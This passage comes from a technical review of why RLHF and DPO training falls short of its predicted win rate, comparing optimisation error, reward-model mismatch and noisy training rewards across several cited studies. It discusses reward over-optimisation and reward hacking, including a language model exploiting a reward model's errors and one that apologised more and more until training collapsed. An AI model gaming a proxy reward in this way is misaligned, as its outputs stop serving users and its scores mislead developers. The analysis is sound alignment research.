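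The oracle runs support part of this conclusion. They show that RLHF-style training can fail badly even with an exact reward, so a shortfall doesn't require errors in the reward model. Such errors may still have contributed to the shortfall in the original RLHF runs. Zhang and Ranganath do not report the win rate of the learned reward's own target, so we can't rule this out.

"Optimisation" is also a broad term here, covering everything between writing down the objective and saving the final model, including the noisy reward, the learning rate and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Every reinforcement learning run used PPO with the same learning rate and library defaults, so the experiment can't show whether the objective is inherently hard to optimise or this particular training set-up optimised it badly.

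## The view that optimisation fails to reach the optimum

Zhang and Ranganath use all 72 reinforcement learning runs to argue that training stops well short of the target distribution. If every run reached its target, the win rate would depend on the reward source, the transform h and β, which together define the target. If most runs stop short, the win rate should depend more on how far each run got, which Zhang and Ranganath judge by the training loss.

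### What the training loss shows

Zhang and Ranganath use Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the runs on two measures and calculates how well the rankings agree. They report p-values, the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the two measures were unrelated. The last column gives the correlation sizes these p-values imply if each of the 72 runs is one data point.

| Measure compared with win rate | p-value | Implied size of rank correlation |
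|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.0000827 | 0.45 |
| β | 0.133 | 0.18 |
| Source of reward | 0.968 | below 0.01 |

The correlation between training loss and win rate is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is moderate. At 0.45, it means the loss accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the win rate ranks (0.45² ≈ 0.20). The true correlation may be stronger, because random variation between runs weakens the measured one.

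The other two p-values are weak evidence that β and the reward source don't matter. With 72 runs, a correlation must be about 0.23 to give a p-value of 0.05, so this test could easily miss a modest effect of β. A rank correlation also detects only a steady rise or fall, but RLHF's win rate on OpenAssistant rose and then fell as β decreased.

The correlation for the reward source may be near zero because two opposite patterns cancel out. With the logit, the oracle did worse than the reward model in all eight comparisons. If Zhang and Ranganath ranked the oracle as the most accurate source, the more accurate sources must have done better on balance with the identity or the log, since otherwise the overall correlation would be clearly negative. The oracle may therefore do worse only with the logit.

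Zhang and Ranganath also don't define "training loss". The most likely candidate is PPO's policy loss, because they used it to choose which version of each model to keep. This loss is a poor measure of how close a model is to its target. It is the clipped product of advantage and probability ratio, averaged over the batch and negated. At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1, so the loss is minus the average advantage. PPO implementations commonly rescale the advantages in a batch to average zero, so this first loss is also zero. Further steps lower it by raising the probability of tokens that did better than predicted.

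A low policy loss therefore shows that the latest updates moved the model a long way in the direction the batch favoured. If the model had reached its target, the batch would favour no direction, because the reward minus the KL penalty would be the same for every response, at β log Z. The policy loss would then be close to zero, as it would also be for a model that had failed to learn anything.

If the plotted loss also included the value function's errors, it would depend on the scale of the rewards, which is much larger with the logit than with the identity. The objective isn't comparable between transforms either. In the toy case at β = 1, with the average of h(P) as the reward, the objective's maximum is 0.51 with the identity and 0.45 with the logit. The identity has the higher maximum, but its target has a win rate of 52.0%, compared with 68.6% for the logit's target. A pooled correlation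 between loss and win rate can therefore arise because the transform, β or dataset affects both.

A better measure is the KL divergence from the trained model to its target. By the derivation of the target, this equals log Z − J/β, where J is the objective's value. It is zero at the target for any transform or β, and one can estimate it from samples, although estimating Z is hard when β is small. Zhang and Ranganath don't report it.

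The oracle runs that ended clearly below 50% fell short even with an exact reward, so the case for optimisation error doesn't depend on this correlation. The correlation doesn't show why training stops short.

### How a flat objective slows training

One reason optimisation may fall short of the optimum is that the reward barely distinguishes between the responses the model writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using the reward variance, which for one prompt is the average squared difference between a response's reward and the average reward of the model's responses. It also equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses drawn independently from the model.

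Their main theorem gives a minimum training time:

time to raise the average reward by γ ≥ c / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

The variance is computed for the model before training and averaged over the training prompts. The constant c depends on γ, the KL weight, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. If c stays the same, reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time by a factor of 10. The gain γ can be measured in any reward, including the true one, no matter which reward the model trains on. The theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1, exact gradients and very small steps.

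The idea is easiest to see in a model that has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. (The transform of the same name is a different thing.) The model exponentiates these numbers and rescales them to get probabilities. Raising the logit of response y changes the average reward at the rate

π(y) × ( r(y) − average reward )

This product is small if the response is rare or if its reward is close to the average. When reward variance is low, every response meets at least one of these conditions, because the likely responses all score about the same and any response with an unusual score is rare. The gradient combines these rates for all responses, so it is also small, and the objective is nearly flat around the starting point.

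In this simple model, the size of the gradient can't exceed the standard deviation of the reward. The squared size is the sum of π(y)² × (r(y) − average)². The variance is the same sum with π(y) instead of π(y)², and squaring a probability never makes it larger. The KL penalty doesn't help at the start of training, because its gradient is zero when the model equals the reference model.

In the toy case, the average reward is 0.46 and the variance is 0.55. The rates are +0.21 for A, −0.03 for B and −0.19 for C, so training begins by moving probability from C to A, as it should.

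The new step in the proof by Razin and colleagues shows that a gradient that starts small does not grow quickly, because the objective's higher derivatives are also small when the variance is low. Razin, Zhou and colleagues had already proved that low variance makes the gradient itself small, for an objective without a KL penalty, in *Vanishing gradients in reinforcement finetuning of language models* (2023). Theorists knew before then that gradients vanish when a policy almost always makes the same choice, but language models are rarely so certain. The 2023 result also covers a model that writes varied responses, provided that they score alike.

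Known remedies are hard to use at this scale. Natural policy gradient corrects for the flatness in theory, but it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the matrix would have about 8 × 10¹⁸ entries. Entropy regularisation rewards a model for spreading its probability widely, but Razin and colleagues note that it often doesn't noticeably improve language generation because there are so many possible outputs.

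The theorem limits how fast training can be, but it doesn't guarantee fast training when the variance is high, because other obstacles may remain.

### Why accuracy doesn't prevent it

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing the toy scores by 100, to 0.026, 0.0041 and 0, leaves accuracy unchanged but cuts the variance by a factor of 10,000 and the gradient by a factor of 100. If we also divide β by 100, the target distribution and its 68.6% win rate stay the same, but the simple model above takes 100 times as long to get there at the same learning rate.

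A higher learning rate would fix this case, and widely used optimisers such as Adam already largely adjust for the scale of the gradient. The problem is harder when training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples. If the model's responses differ little in reward, random errors in the estimate can hide the true gradient, and multiplying all the rewards amplifies both. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling up the rewards didn't change their results.

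They also prove that, for any starting model, some perfectly accurate reward makes training arbitrarily slow, while another reward ranks almost every pair wrongly but trains the model quickly. The second reward scores one good response far above all the others and reverses the order of the rest. With 1,000 possible responses, it would rank at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, yet the model would soon learn to write the good response. The proof uses the simple model with one logit per response, and the fast case requires a small KL weight.

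This result shows that training on an accurate reward can be slow, but not that it usually is. Razin and colleagues show that at almost any level of accuracy, training is fast with some rewards and slow with others. They also point out that accuracy remains valuable, because training on an inaccurate reward can eventually lower the true reward. For best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because choosing the best of n responses only requires ranking them correctly.

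Perfect accuracy in this sense is a weaker condition than Zhang and Ranganath's exact oracle reward, because a reward that ranks every pair correctly can still cause reward mismatch. But an exact reward can also have low variance if the reference model writes responses of nearly equal quality, because the correct scores are then nearly equal.

### Training on the ground truth

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8b, which Zhang and Ranganath also used. They treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and used its scores to relabel preference data from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They trained reward models on 80% of the data and used the rest as prompts for reinforcement learning.

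The experiments varied the training pairs to get reward models with different variances. At one extreme, all the pairs came from the model about to be trained. At the other, all came from UltraFeedback, whose responses are quite different. The experiments also included a perfectly accurate reward with low variance, made by squeezing the ground truth scores together without changing their order. All the rewards were put on the same scale before their variance was measured.

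| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model, 75% own pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, 50% own pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model, 25% own pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Reward model, no own pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
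| Squeezed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Razin and colleagues used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. They trained for six epochs (passes through the prompts), with three runs per reward, and measured the average reward of ten responses to each prompt.

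The squeezed ground truth raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the training reward and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the increase in the true reward, at −0.28 when measured on the model's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. The best predictor was an average of variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94.

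These correlations come from only a few rewards, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to optimise. Including it helps make the correlation with accuracy negative, and they say that other sets of reward models could show a different relationship. The link with variance is more convincing because the theorem predicts it and they found similar results with a smaller Pythia model, different fine-tuning data and a different ground truth.

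In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself did. This fits the theory, since the true reward had a lower variance than all five learned reward models. The learned models' advantage faded with longer training. The true reward levelled off sooner under them, and it could fall as the language model began to exploit their errors.

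So an exact reward can be a worse choice for a short training run. But the ground truth run still improved the model, though slowly, whereas Zhang and Ranganath's oracle runs with the logit brought no improvement on average. The experiments also differ in ways that could matter. ArmoRM scores one response at a time, while the oracle compares each response with a random opponent, which adds noise. Razin and colleagues measured how much the reward increased but didn't calculate the target distribution, so their experiment doesn't show how close any run came to its expected win rate.

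A second experiment used four publicly available reward models to train several Pythia and Llama models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every language model and produced the largest increase in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise accordingly. High variance makes the reward used in training rise faster, whether or not that reward is accurate. The best reward model also differed between language models, as the theory predicts, because reward variance depends on which responses a language model tends to write.

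### Why training learns rare responses slowly

The same formula explains why a good response can take a long time to become common. In the toy case, A is by far the best response, but the reference model writes it only 10% of the time. A's logit rises at a rate equal to π(A) times the gap between A's reward and the average, so a rare response's logit rises slowly even if its reward is excellent. A given increase in the logit also adds less to a small probability than to a moderate one. Together, these effects make A's probability grow at a rate roughly proportional to its square.

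A simple model treats B and C as a single alternative with a fixed lower score and ignores the KL penalty. In this model, A takes about 8 times as long to reach a probability of 50% if it starts at 1% instead of 10%, and about 76 times as long if it starts at 0.1%. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' upper limit on the training time in the fast case, which is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the good response's starting probability.

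Sampling slows training further. If the model generates one response per prompt and A has a probability of 10%, then on average nine out of ten updates on that prompt contain no example of A and can only reward or penalise B or C. At a probability of 1%, this is true of 99 out of 100 updates.

The target distribution does not depend on how long training would take to reach it. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), and at small β this factor is enormous. Suppose the reference model wrote A once in a million times and split the rest between B and C in the usual proportions. At β = 0.1, the target would still write A more than 99.9% of the time. The expected win rate would therefore be high, but almost all of it would depend on A, which training would probably never sample.

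One reason to expect optimisation error to grow as β shrinks is that a smaller β moves the target further towards rare responses, which training learns most slowly. The observed win rates partly fit this expectation, since DPO fell short only at small β.

The calculation exaggerates the problem for real language models in one respect. It treats every response as separate, so learning about one has no effect on the others. In a neural network, raising the probability of one clear and helpful answer also raises that of similar answers. Progress therefore depends on how often the model writes a good kind of response, and a kind can be common even when each individual response of that kind is extremely rare.

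### Whether low variance explains the oracle's failure

Zhang and Ranganath's oracle seems unlikely to produce a flat objective, because they sharpened it by multiplying its log odds by five. This multiplies the variance of the logit reward by 25. In the toy case, the variance would rise from 0.55 to about 14.

However, sharpening only changes the scale of this reward. If the unsharpened oracle gave similar rewards to the reference model's responses, the useful signal would still be small relative to the sampling noise after sharpening. The scaling test by Razin and colleagues suggests that larger rewards alone wouldn't help. Checking for this problem would require comparing how much rewards differ between responses to the same prompt with the noise, but Zhang and Ranganath don't report this comparison for any of their rewards.

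The expected win rate of supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses gives an indirect measure of how much the model's responses vary in quality, because it equals 50% plus twice the variance of the responses' chances of winning. An expected win rate of 55% would imply a variance of 0.025, or a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points between responses to the same prompt. This measures differences in the chance of winning rather than in log odds, but it would show whether the responses really differed in quality according to the oracle.

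An explanation based on low variance also has to account for the gap between the expected and achieved win rates, not just a low win rate. If the true reward hardly varies and β is large, the target is close to the reference model and the expected win rate is close to 50%, so a model that barely moves isn't far short of it. A flat objective produces a large shortfall only when β is small enough to turn small differences in reward into large differences in probability. The low-variance explanation therefore fits the runs at β = 0.01 and 0.001 better than those at β = 1.

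Low reward variance does not easily explain the four oracle runs that made the model worse, one of which ended at a 42% win rate. The theorem by Razin and colleagues holds for any reward function, including the chance of losing to the reference model, so low variance slows a decline as much as an improvement, at least with exact gradients. A flat objective alone would leave the win rate near 50%. The drop to 42% needs another cause, such as noisy updates that push the model in random directions while the true gradient is too weak to correct them.

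The learned judge raises a similar difficulty. Its runs did better on average than the oracle's, although both rewards had the same form and the same noise. Low variance could explain this only if the judge separated the reference model's responses more clearly than the oracle did. That is possible, since all five learned reward models in the experiment by Razin and colleagues had a higher variance than the ground truth, but nobody has measured the separation for these two classifiers.

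### The same idea in DPO

Low variance may also affect methods without reinforcement learning. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to DPO. It defines a prompt's preference variance as the variance, across pairs of the model's responses to that prompt, of the probability that the first response is preferred to the second. "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low preference variance because nearly all the answers mean the same thing. "How to hack a computer?" has a high one because the answers range from refusals to harmful instructions.

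According to one theorem, the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance, where the preferences are calculated from the model's own DPO scores. Taken literally, this can't hold at the start of training. At that point the model is identical to the reference model, so every DPO score is zero, every preference is 50% and the variance is zero. The bound would make the first gradient zero, and DPO would never begin to learn, but the first gradient is generally not zero if the labels favour some responses over others. The theorem seems to need a further assumption about the labels, so the experiments are better evidence.

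In those experiments, Guo and colleagues estimated each prompt's preference variance with a separate reward model before training. They then trained DPO models on prompts from four datasets and evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. Models trained on high-variance prompts did better than those trained on random or low-variance prompts. On UltraFeedback with its original human labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance worked better than training on the whole dataset. This supports the view that models learn little from prompts whose responses are hard to tell apart. The results don't show how close DPO gets to its target distribution, because the benchmarks only compare trained models with each other.

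If low variance also slows DPO, it can't easily explain why DPO at large β came close to its expected win rate in Zhang and Ranganath's experiment while RLHF did not. The explanation might still hold, because DPO learns from the stored responses in the dataset, while PPO learns from responses the model generates during training. Even though the reference model had trained on the stored responses, those for a given prompt could differ more in quality than the model's own, which would have given DPO a stronger signal.

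## The view that the reward is wrong

Reward mismatch can also make the win rate lower than predicted. If this is the main problem, better optimisation won't close the gap and could widen it.

Many experiments support this view. In them, the learned reward kept rising while the true quality of the responses fell. The same happens with best-of-n, which doesn't train the language model, so failed training can't be the reason.

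### Reward over-optimisation

The standard name for this pattern is reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response with the higher gold score. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score as the language model moved away from its starting point.

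The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, two simple formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a measures how much the proxy helps at first, and b measures how quickly its errors outweigh that help. Under the second formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its initial level when d is e times as large, which makes the KL divergence about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Beyond that point, the trained model scores lower than the model it started from. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

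Larger proxy reward models had a smaller *b*, but in reinforcement learning *a* hardly changed with their size. A larger reward model therefore didn't speed up the early improvement much, but it postponed the decline. The size of the language model mattered less. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

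Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. If it holds generally, tuning β can at best stop the model near the peak gold score and can't raise that peak.

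Random error in the reward can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the true score's variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for high noise values, so the true score rises only three quarters as fast as the proxy, but it still rises. For the true score to fall, the errors must get worse as training changes the model. Gao and colleagues think this happens because the model leaves the range of responses on which the proxy was accurate. They give the example of a proxy that learns that longer answers are better, which is true of its training data but stops being true for very long answers.

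They optimised the proxies rather than the gold model, so their results don't show how close PPO would have come to its target with a perfect reward.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rise and fall as consistent across model sizes and methods, including those that train on preferences without a separate reward model. With those methods, the fall can begin before the first pass through the data is complete. The usual remedy is to collect new labels on the current model's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same distance into k such rounds would add b × d × log k to the gold score, so going from two rounds to four would help only as much as going from one to two. The survey cites later work by Wolf and colleagues that also found diminishing gains.

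Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the highest achievable gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. In its theory, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. The expected reward of a response that nobody has compared is then just the average, so the data can only help to choose among the responses that appear in comparisons, of which there are at most 2M. The best of N normal draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average, which gives the rule. The theory also limits the gain from a KL divergence of K to √(2K) standard deviations, so collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

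The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted the peaks well, with an R² of 0.99 for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted that proxy almost as well but did significantly worse for the larger ones. Under either formula, the benefit of more data grows slowly. The square root of log M grows by only 40% as M grows 500-fold across this range.

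Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and exponential tilting instead of training language models on these rewards. Exponential tilting reweights 8,192 sampled responses per prompt by the exponential of the proxy score to estimate the learned reward's target distribution. Their results therefore measure the loss caused by an imperfect reward when there is no optimisation error, although in gold reward rather than win rate.

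### Why errors among the best responses matter most

A reward model learns from pairs of responses that the original language model wrote, and its accuracy is usually measured on similar pairs. RLHF then moves the language model towards the responses that score highest, which may be rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three responses that the initial model writes 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score, which is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the others. The rare response therefore gets the highest reward, although it is the worst of the three. When the initial model writes two different responses, the reward still ranks them correctly 92% of the time, because the rare response seldom appears.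 The target distribution raises average quality from the initial model's 0.74 to 0.82 at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.02 it puts 86% of its probability on the rare response and average quality falls to 0.47.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case from real training, in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The language model apologised more and more until training collapsed.

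*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out how much the location of the errors matters. It assumes that the reference model's responses are spread evenly from worst to best, that the faulty reward gives the right spread of scores but puts some responses in the wrong order, and that training reaches the target distribution. Under these assumptions, the target's KL divergence depends only on β, but its win rate also depends on which responses are misplaced. This is because the target weights a response with score u (from 0 to 1) by exp(u/β), which is much larger for high scores.

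The table applies their formula to two faulty rewards. One reverses the order of the worse half of the responses, and the other reverses the order of the better half. Each ranks 75% of all pairs correctly.

| β | KL from reference | Correct reward | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58.2% | 56.6% | 55.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 80.7% | 79.2% | 63.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90.0% | 89.8% | 59.5% |
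| 0.01 | 3.61 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 51.0% |

Errors in the worse half barely lower the win rate once β is small. Errors in the better half lower it by 30 points at β = 0.1, and they make it rise and then fall as β shrinks. Zhang and Ranganath's RLHF runs on OpenAssistant show the same rise and fall, which is what we would expect from a reward model that can't distinguish good responses from excellent ones. Their reward model's accuracy of about 82% doesn't rule this out, because that figure averages over all kinds of pairs.

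Reward models do seem to be less accurate when comparing high-quality responses. Zhang and colleagues tested rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. The rubric scores matched the judge's preferences 66% to 70% of the time on pairs of responses from a weaker model, but only 40% to 49% of the time on pairs from a stronger model. Ties count as errors, and the rubrics often gave two good responses the same score, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean they were worse than guessing.

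### Improving the reward while keeping the algorithm

If the reward is at fault, fixing it should help even when the training algorithm stays the same, and it did in *Chasing the Tail*. The researchers refined their rubrics by asking GPT-4.1 what distinguished the best responses from each other, then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with each set of rubrics. GPT-4.1 also judged the trained models' responses against those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger related model. Refinement raised the win rate from 31% to 40% on general prompts and from 22% to 34% on medical ones. In longer runs, models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse quickly, while those trained on the refined rubrics declined much later.

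This doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, though. Refined rubrics also give different scores to responses that used to tie, and the higher reward variance could speed up training by itself.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to fix the reward without new labels. They argue that if a reward model is too simple to match the true preferences everywhere, even unlimited data from the old model will fit it best to that model's responses, not to the new model's. Their method pauses training to retrain the reward model, giving more weight to the labelled responses that the current model is more likely to write. They tested it on a summarisation task with Pythia-2.8b, the model size Zhang and Ranganath used. With one run per method, ordinary PPO beat the dataset's own summaries 47% of the time and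 the new method beat them 75% of the time, according to a gold reward model.

The method also changes the KL penalty, so these numbers support the reward explanation less strongly than they seem to. After each pause, it measures the distance from the current model instead of the original one. Ackermann and colleagues tested the changes separately on a model with 1 billion parameters. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the new KL penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came without any change to the reward. The correction to the reward was also very mild, because the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable. This turns a million-fold difference in probability into a difference of 1.4%. The remaining 4 points are not much more than the variation between random seeds, which had a standard deviation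 of 2.7 points for PPO in their main experiment. In this case, ordinary PPO hadn't made full use of the original reward, which was still good enough to guide further improvement.

A robotics experiment provides much clearer evidence that the reward was wrong. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, tried to train a simulated robot arm to push two objects to a goal together, not one at a time. A simulated person with a known reward function ranked 150 sets of three videos, and the researchers trained an image-based reward model on the rankings, as in RLHF. The robot hardly ever succeeded. To find out whether the optimiser or the reward was at fault, the researchers compared the learned reward with the true success rate during training. After 350 epochs the learned reward was high but true success was still near zero, so the optimiser was working and the reward was wrong.

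They also trained the robot on the true reward with the same algorithm and settings, and it succeeded about 70% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath made the same kind of swap and got the opposite result. The RLHF reward model had responded to irrelevant parts of the image, such as the robot arm and the background. But a correct reward isn't always necessary. The researchers' own method also reached about 70% success, though its reward had a rank correlation of only 0.59 with the true one, compared with 0.38 for the RLHF reward.

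### The test against the oracle

Training on the oracle lowered the win rate in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, but it should have closed much of the gap if reward mismatch had been the main cause. The mismatch could still have been large if switching to the oracle increased optimisation error by even more, but then optimisation error would be the bigger problem in the oracle runs.

The result is weak evidence of how often the reward is at fault outside this experiment. Zhang and Ranganath's reward model had an easy task, because another model of the same size produced all its labels and also judged the results. In practice the labels come from people, who disagree and sometimes choose a response that only looks better. Gao and colleagues also left out the difference between the labels and what people actually want, and they regard this as the main limitation of their work. A developer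 whose model disappoints real users may well have a reward problem that neither experiment could detect.

Some mismatch may also remain in the oracle runs, because the oracle's preferences may violate the Bradley-Terry assumption. With the logit transform, the reward for a response is its average log odds against the reference model's responses. This average ranks responses in the same order as their win rates if Bradley-Terry holds, but otherwise the two orders can differ.

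Suppose the reference model writes response D 30% of the time, E almost 70% and F only 0.1%, and the oracle is indifferent between D and E. Before sharpening, the oracle prefers F to D 80% of the time and F to E 42% of the time. After sharpening, these rates become 99.9% and 16.6%.

| | Against D (30%) | Against E (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F's log odds | 6.93 | −1.61 | 0.95 |
| F's chance of winning | 99.9% | 16.6% | 41.6% |

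D and E have average log odds of about 0, so F gets the highest reward even though it loses most of its comparisons. At β = 0.1, the target distribution puts 93% of its probability on F and has a win rate of about 42%, so a model could match it exactly and still do worse than the reference model. But the general formula for the expected win rate already accounts for this effect, so a violation would lower the predicted win rate and wouldn't by itself create a gap between the prediction and the result.

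The identity transform avoids the problem, because the average of the unchanged probabilities is the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath also trained on the oracle with this transform, and it did better than the logit in seven of eight comparisons. Its average win rate over the four values of β was 59% on OpenAssistant and 61% on HH, compared with 48% and 49% for the logit. Violations of Bradley-Terry could explain part of this difference but are unlikely to explain most of it. The difference is about as large on OpenAssistant as on HH, even though the Bradley-Terry reward model predicted the oracle's choices on OpenAssistant slightly better than the unrestricted judge did. The logit also stretches extreme probabilities, which makes a reward based on one random opponent much noisier.

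The runs with the identity transform are also a cleaner test of the reward explanation, because there the oracle's reward matches the evaluation exactly, apart from noise. The oracle still had no clear advantage over the reward model: it did better in four comparisons and worse in the other four.

This could fit with the evidence for over-optimisation if the learned reward has errors but is easier to train on, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The oracle's sharpened preferences can change abruptly. A small change in wording that moves its original preference from 45% to 55% moves the sharpened one from 27% to 73%. A reward model trained on many labels probably smooths out some of these jumps, and in RLHF it scores each response without drawing an opponent. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, training on learned rewards also raised the true reward faster at first than training on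 the true reward itself.

A further experiment could separate the two effects. Zhang and Ranganath point out that one can train a model to predict a response's average result against the reference model directly, so training no longer needs a random opponent. If the oracle kept labelling new responses as the language model changed, this reward would stay close to the true average and also be smooth. If PPO did much better with this reward than with the oracle itself, the oracle runs failed because their reward was hard to train on.

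## The view that the training set-up is to blame

Replacing the reward model with the oracle changed the accuracy of the reward, but it also introduced a random opponent for every response and log odds that Zhang and Ranganath had multiplied by five. The oracle runs with the logit may have failed because their reward was noisier and more extreme, rather than because accuracy doesn't help. Zhang and Ranganath discuss the noise in an appendix, but the rest of the argument is an inference from their settings and results.

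### The cost of a random opponent

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the reward is the logit of the preference probability, it equals the response's score minus the opponent's. Subtracting the opponent's score doesn't change the target distribution on average, but it adds noise to each comparison, with variance equal to that of the reference model's scores.

In the toy case, this variance is 0.545, which is a standard deviation of 0.74. Response B gets a reward of 0.41 against C, 0 against another B, and −2.20 against A. Suppose one B and one C are sampled in training, each with its own random opponent. The judge prefers B to C, but C gets the higher reward 9% of the time and the same reward another 20% of the time. PPO's value function can't correct for this, because its inputs are the prompt and the response so far, and don't include the opponent.

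At the start of training, the model's scores and its opponents' scores both have a variance of 0.545, so half the variance in the reward is noise from the opponents. This share grows as the model improves, because its own scores vary less while the opponents' scores vary as much as before. When the model writes A 99% of the time, the noise has almost ten times the variance of the signal. Opponent noise should therefore do the most harm at small β, where the target distribution is most concentrated.

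Zhang and Ranganath ran a control that nearly isolates this noise. They again trained on the learned reward model with the logit, but left the random opponent's score in the reward.

| Dataset | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Score alone (RLHF) | 58.5 | 66.7 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| OpenAssistant | Score minus opponent's score | 60.4 | 73.1 | 61.8 | 60.7 |
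| HH | Score alone (RLHF) | 54.6 | 69.4 | 63.9 | 70.5 |
| HH | Score minus opponent's score | 56.9 | 68.7 | 54.6 | 51.8 |

At the two smallest values of β, the opponent lowered the win rate in all four comparisons, by between 1 and 19 points. The largest drop was on HH at β = 0.001, from 70.5% to 51.8%. At the two larger values, it made little difference or seemed to help. On OpenAssistant at β = 0.1, the win rate rose from 66.7% to 73.1%, the highest in any of the reinforcement learning runs. There is no obvious reason why noise would improve training, so this gain more likely reflects variation between single runs. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that dropping the opponent's score reduces gradient variance and generally helps when β is small enough, but not in every setting.

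Judging by the control, noise could account for a little under half of the oracle's disadvantage on HH, where the average win rate over the four values of β was 65% for RLHF, 58% for the reward model with an opponent, and 49% for the oracle. On OpenAssistant the averages were 63%, 64% and 48%, so noise of this size explains none of the oracle's disadvantage there.

The oracle runs may have been noisier, though. In the control, the noise comes from the learned scores, which may vary less than the oracle's sharpened log odds. Zhang and Ranganath don't report how widely either varies.

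Reducing the noise would be simple but would take more calls to the oracle. Averaging over eight opponents cuts the variance to an eighth. Another option is to sample several responses to each prompt and compare them all with the same opponent. Under Bradley-Terry, that opponent's score then cancels when training compares the responses with each other.

### Rewards of 11 and more

A response that the original judge prefers 90% of the time has log odds of 2.2. Sharpening multiplies the log odds by five, so the response's reward with the logit is 11. A 99% preference gives a reward of 23, and a 99.9% preference gives 34.5. With the identity, the reward is the probability itself, so it cannot exceed 1.

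Large rewards aren't harmful in themselves. Under Bradley-Terry, sharpening multiplies the signal and the opponent noise by the same factor. PPO implementations also commonly standardise the advantages in each batch, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which removes the overall scale. But standardising doesn't shrink an outlier relative to the rest. Suppose one response in a batch of 128 gets a reward of 34.5, and the other rewards average zero with a standard deviation of 3. That response accounts for about half the variance in the batch, so the update depends heavily on a single comparison with one random opponent.

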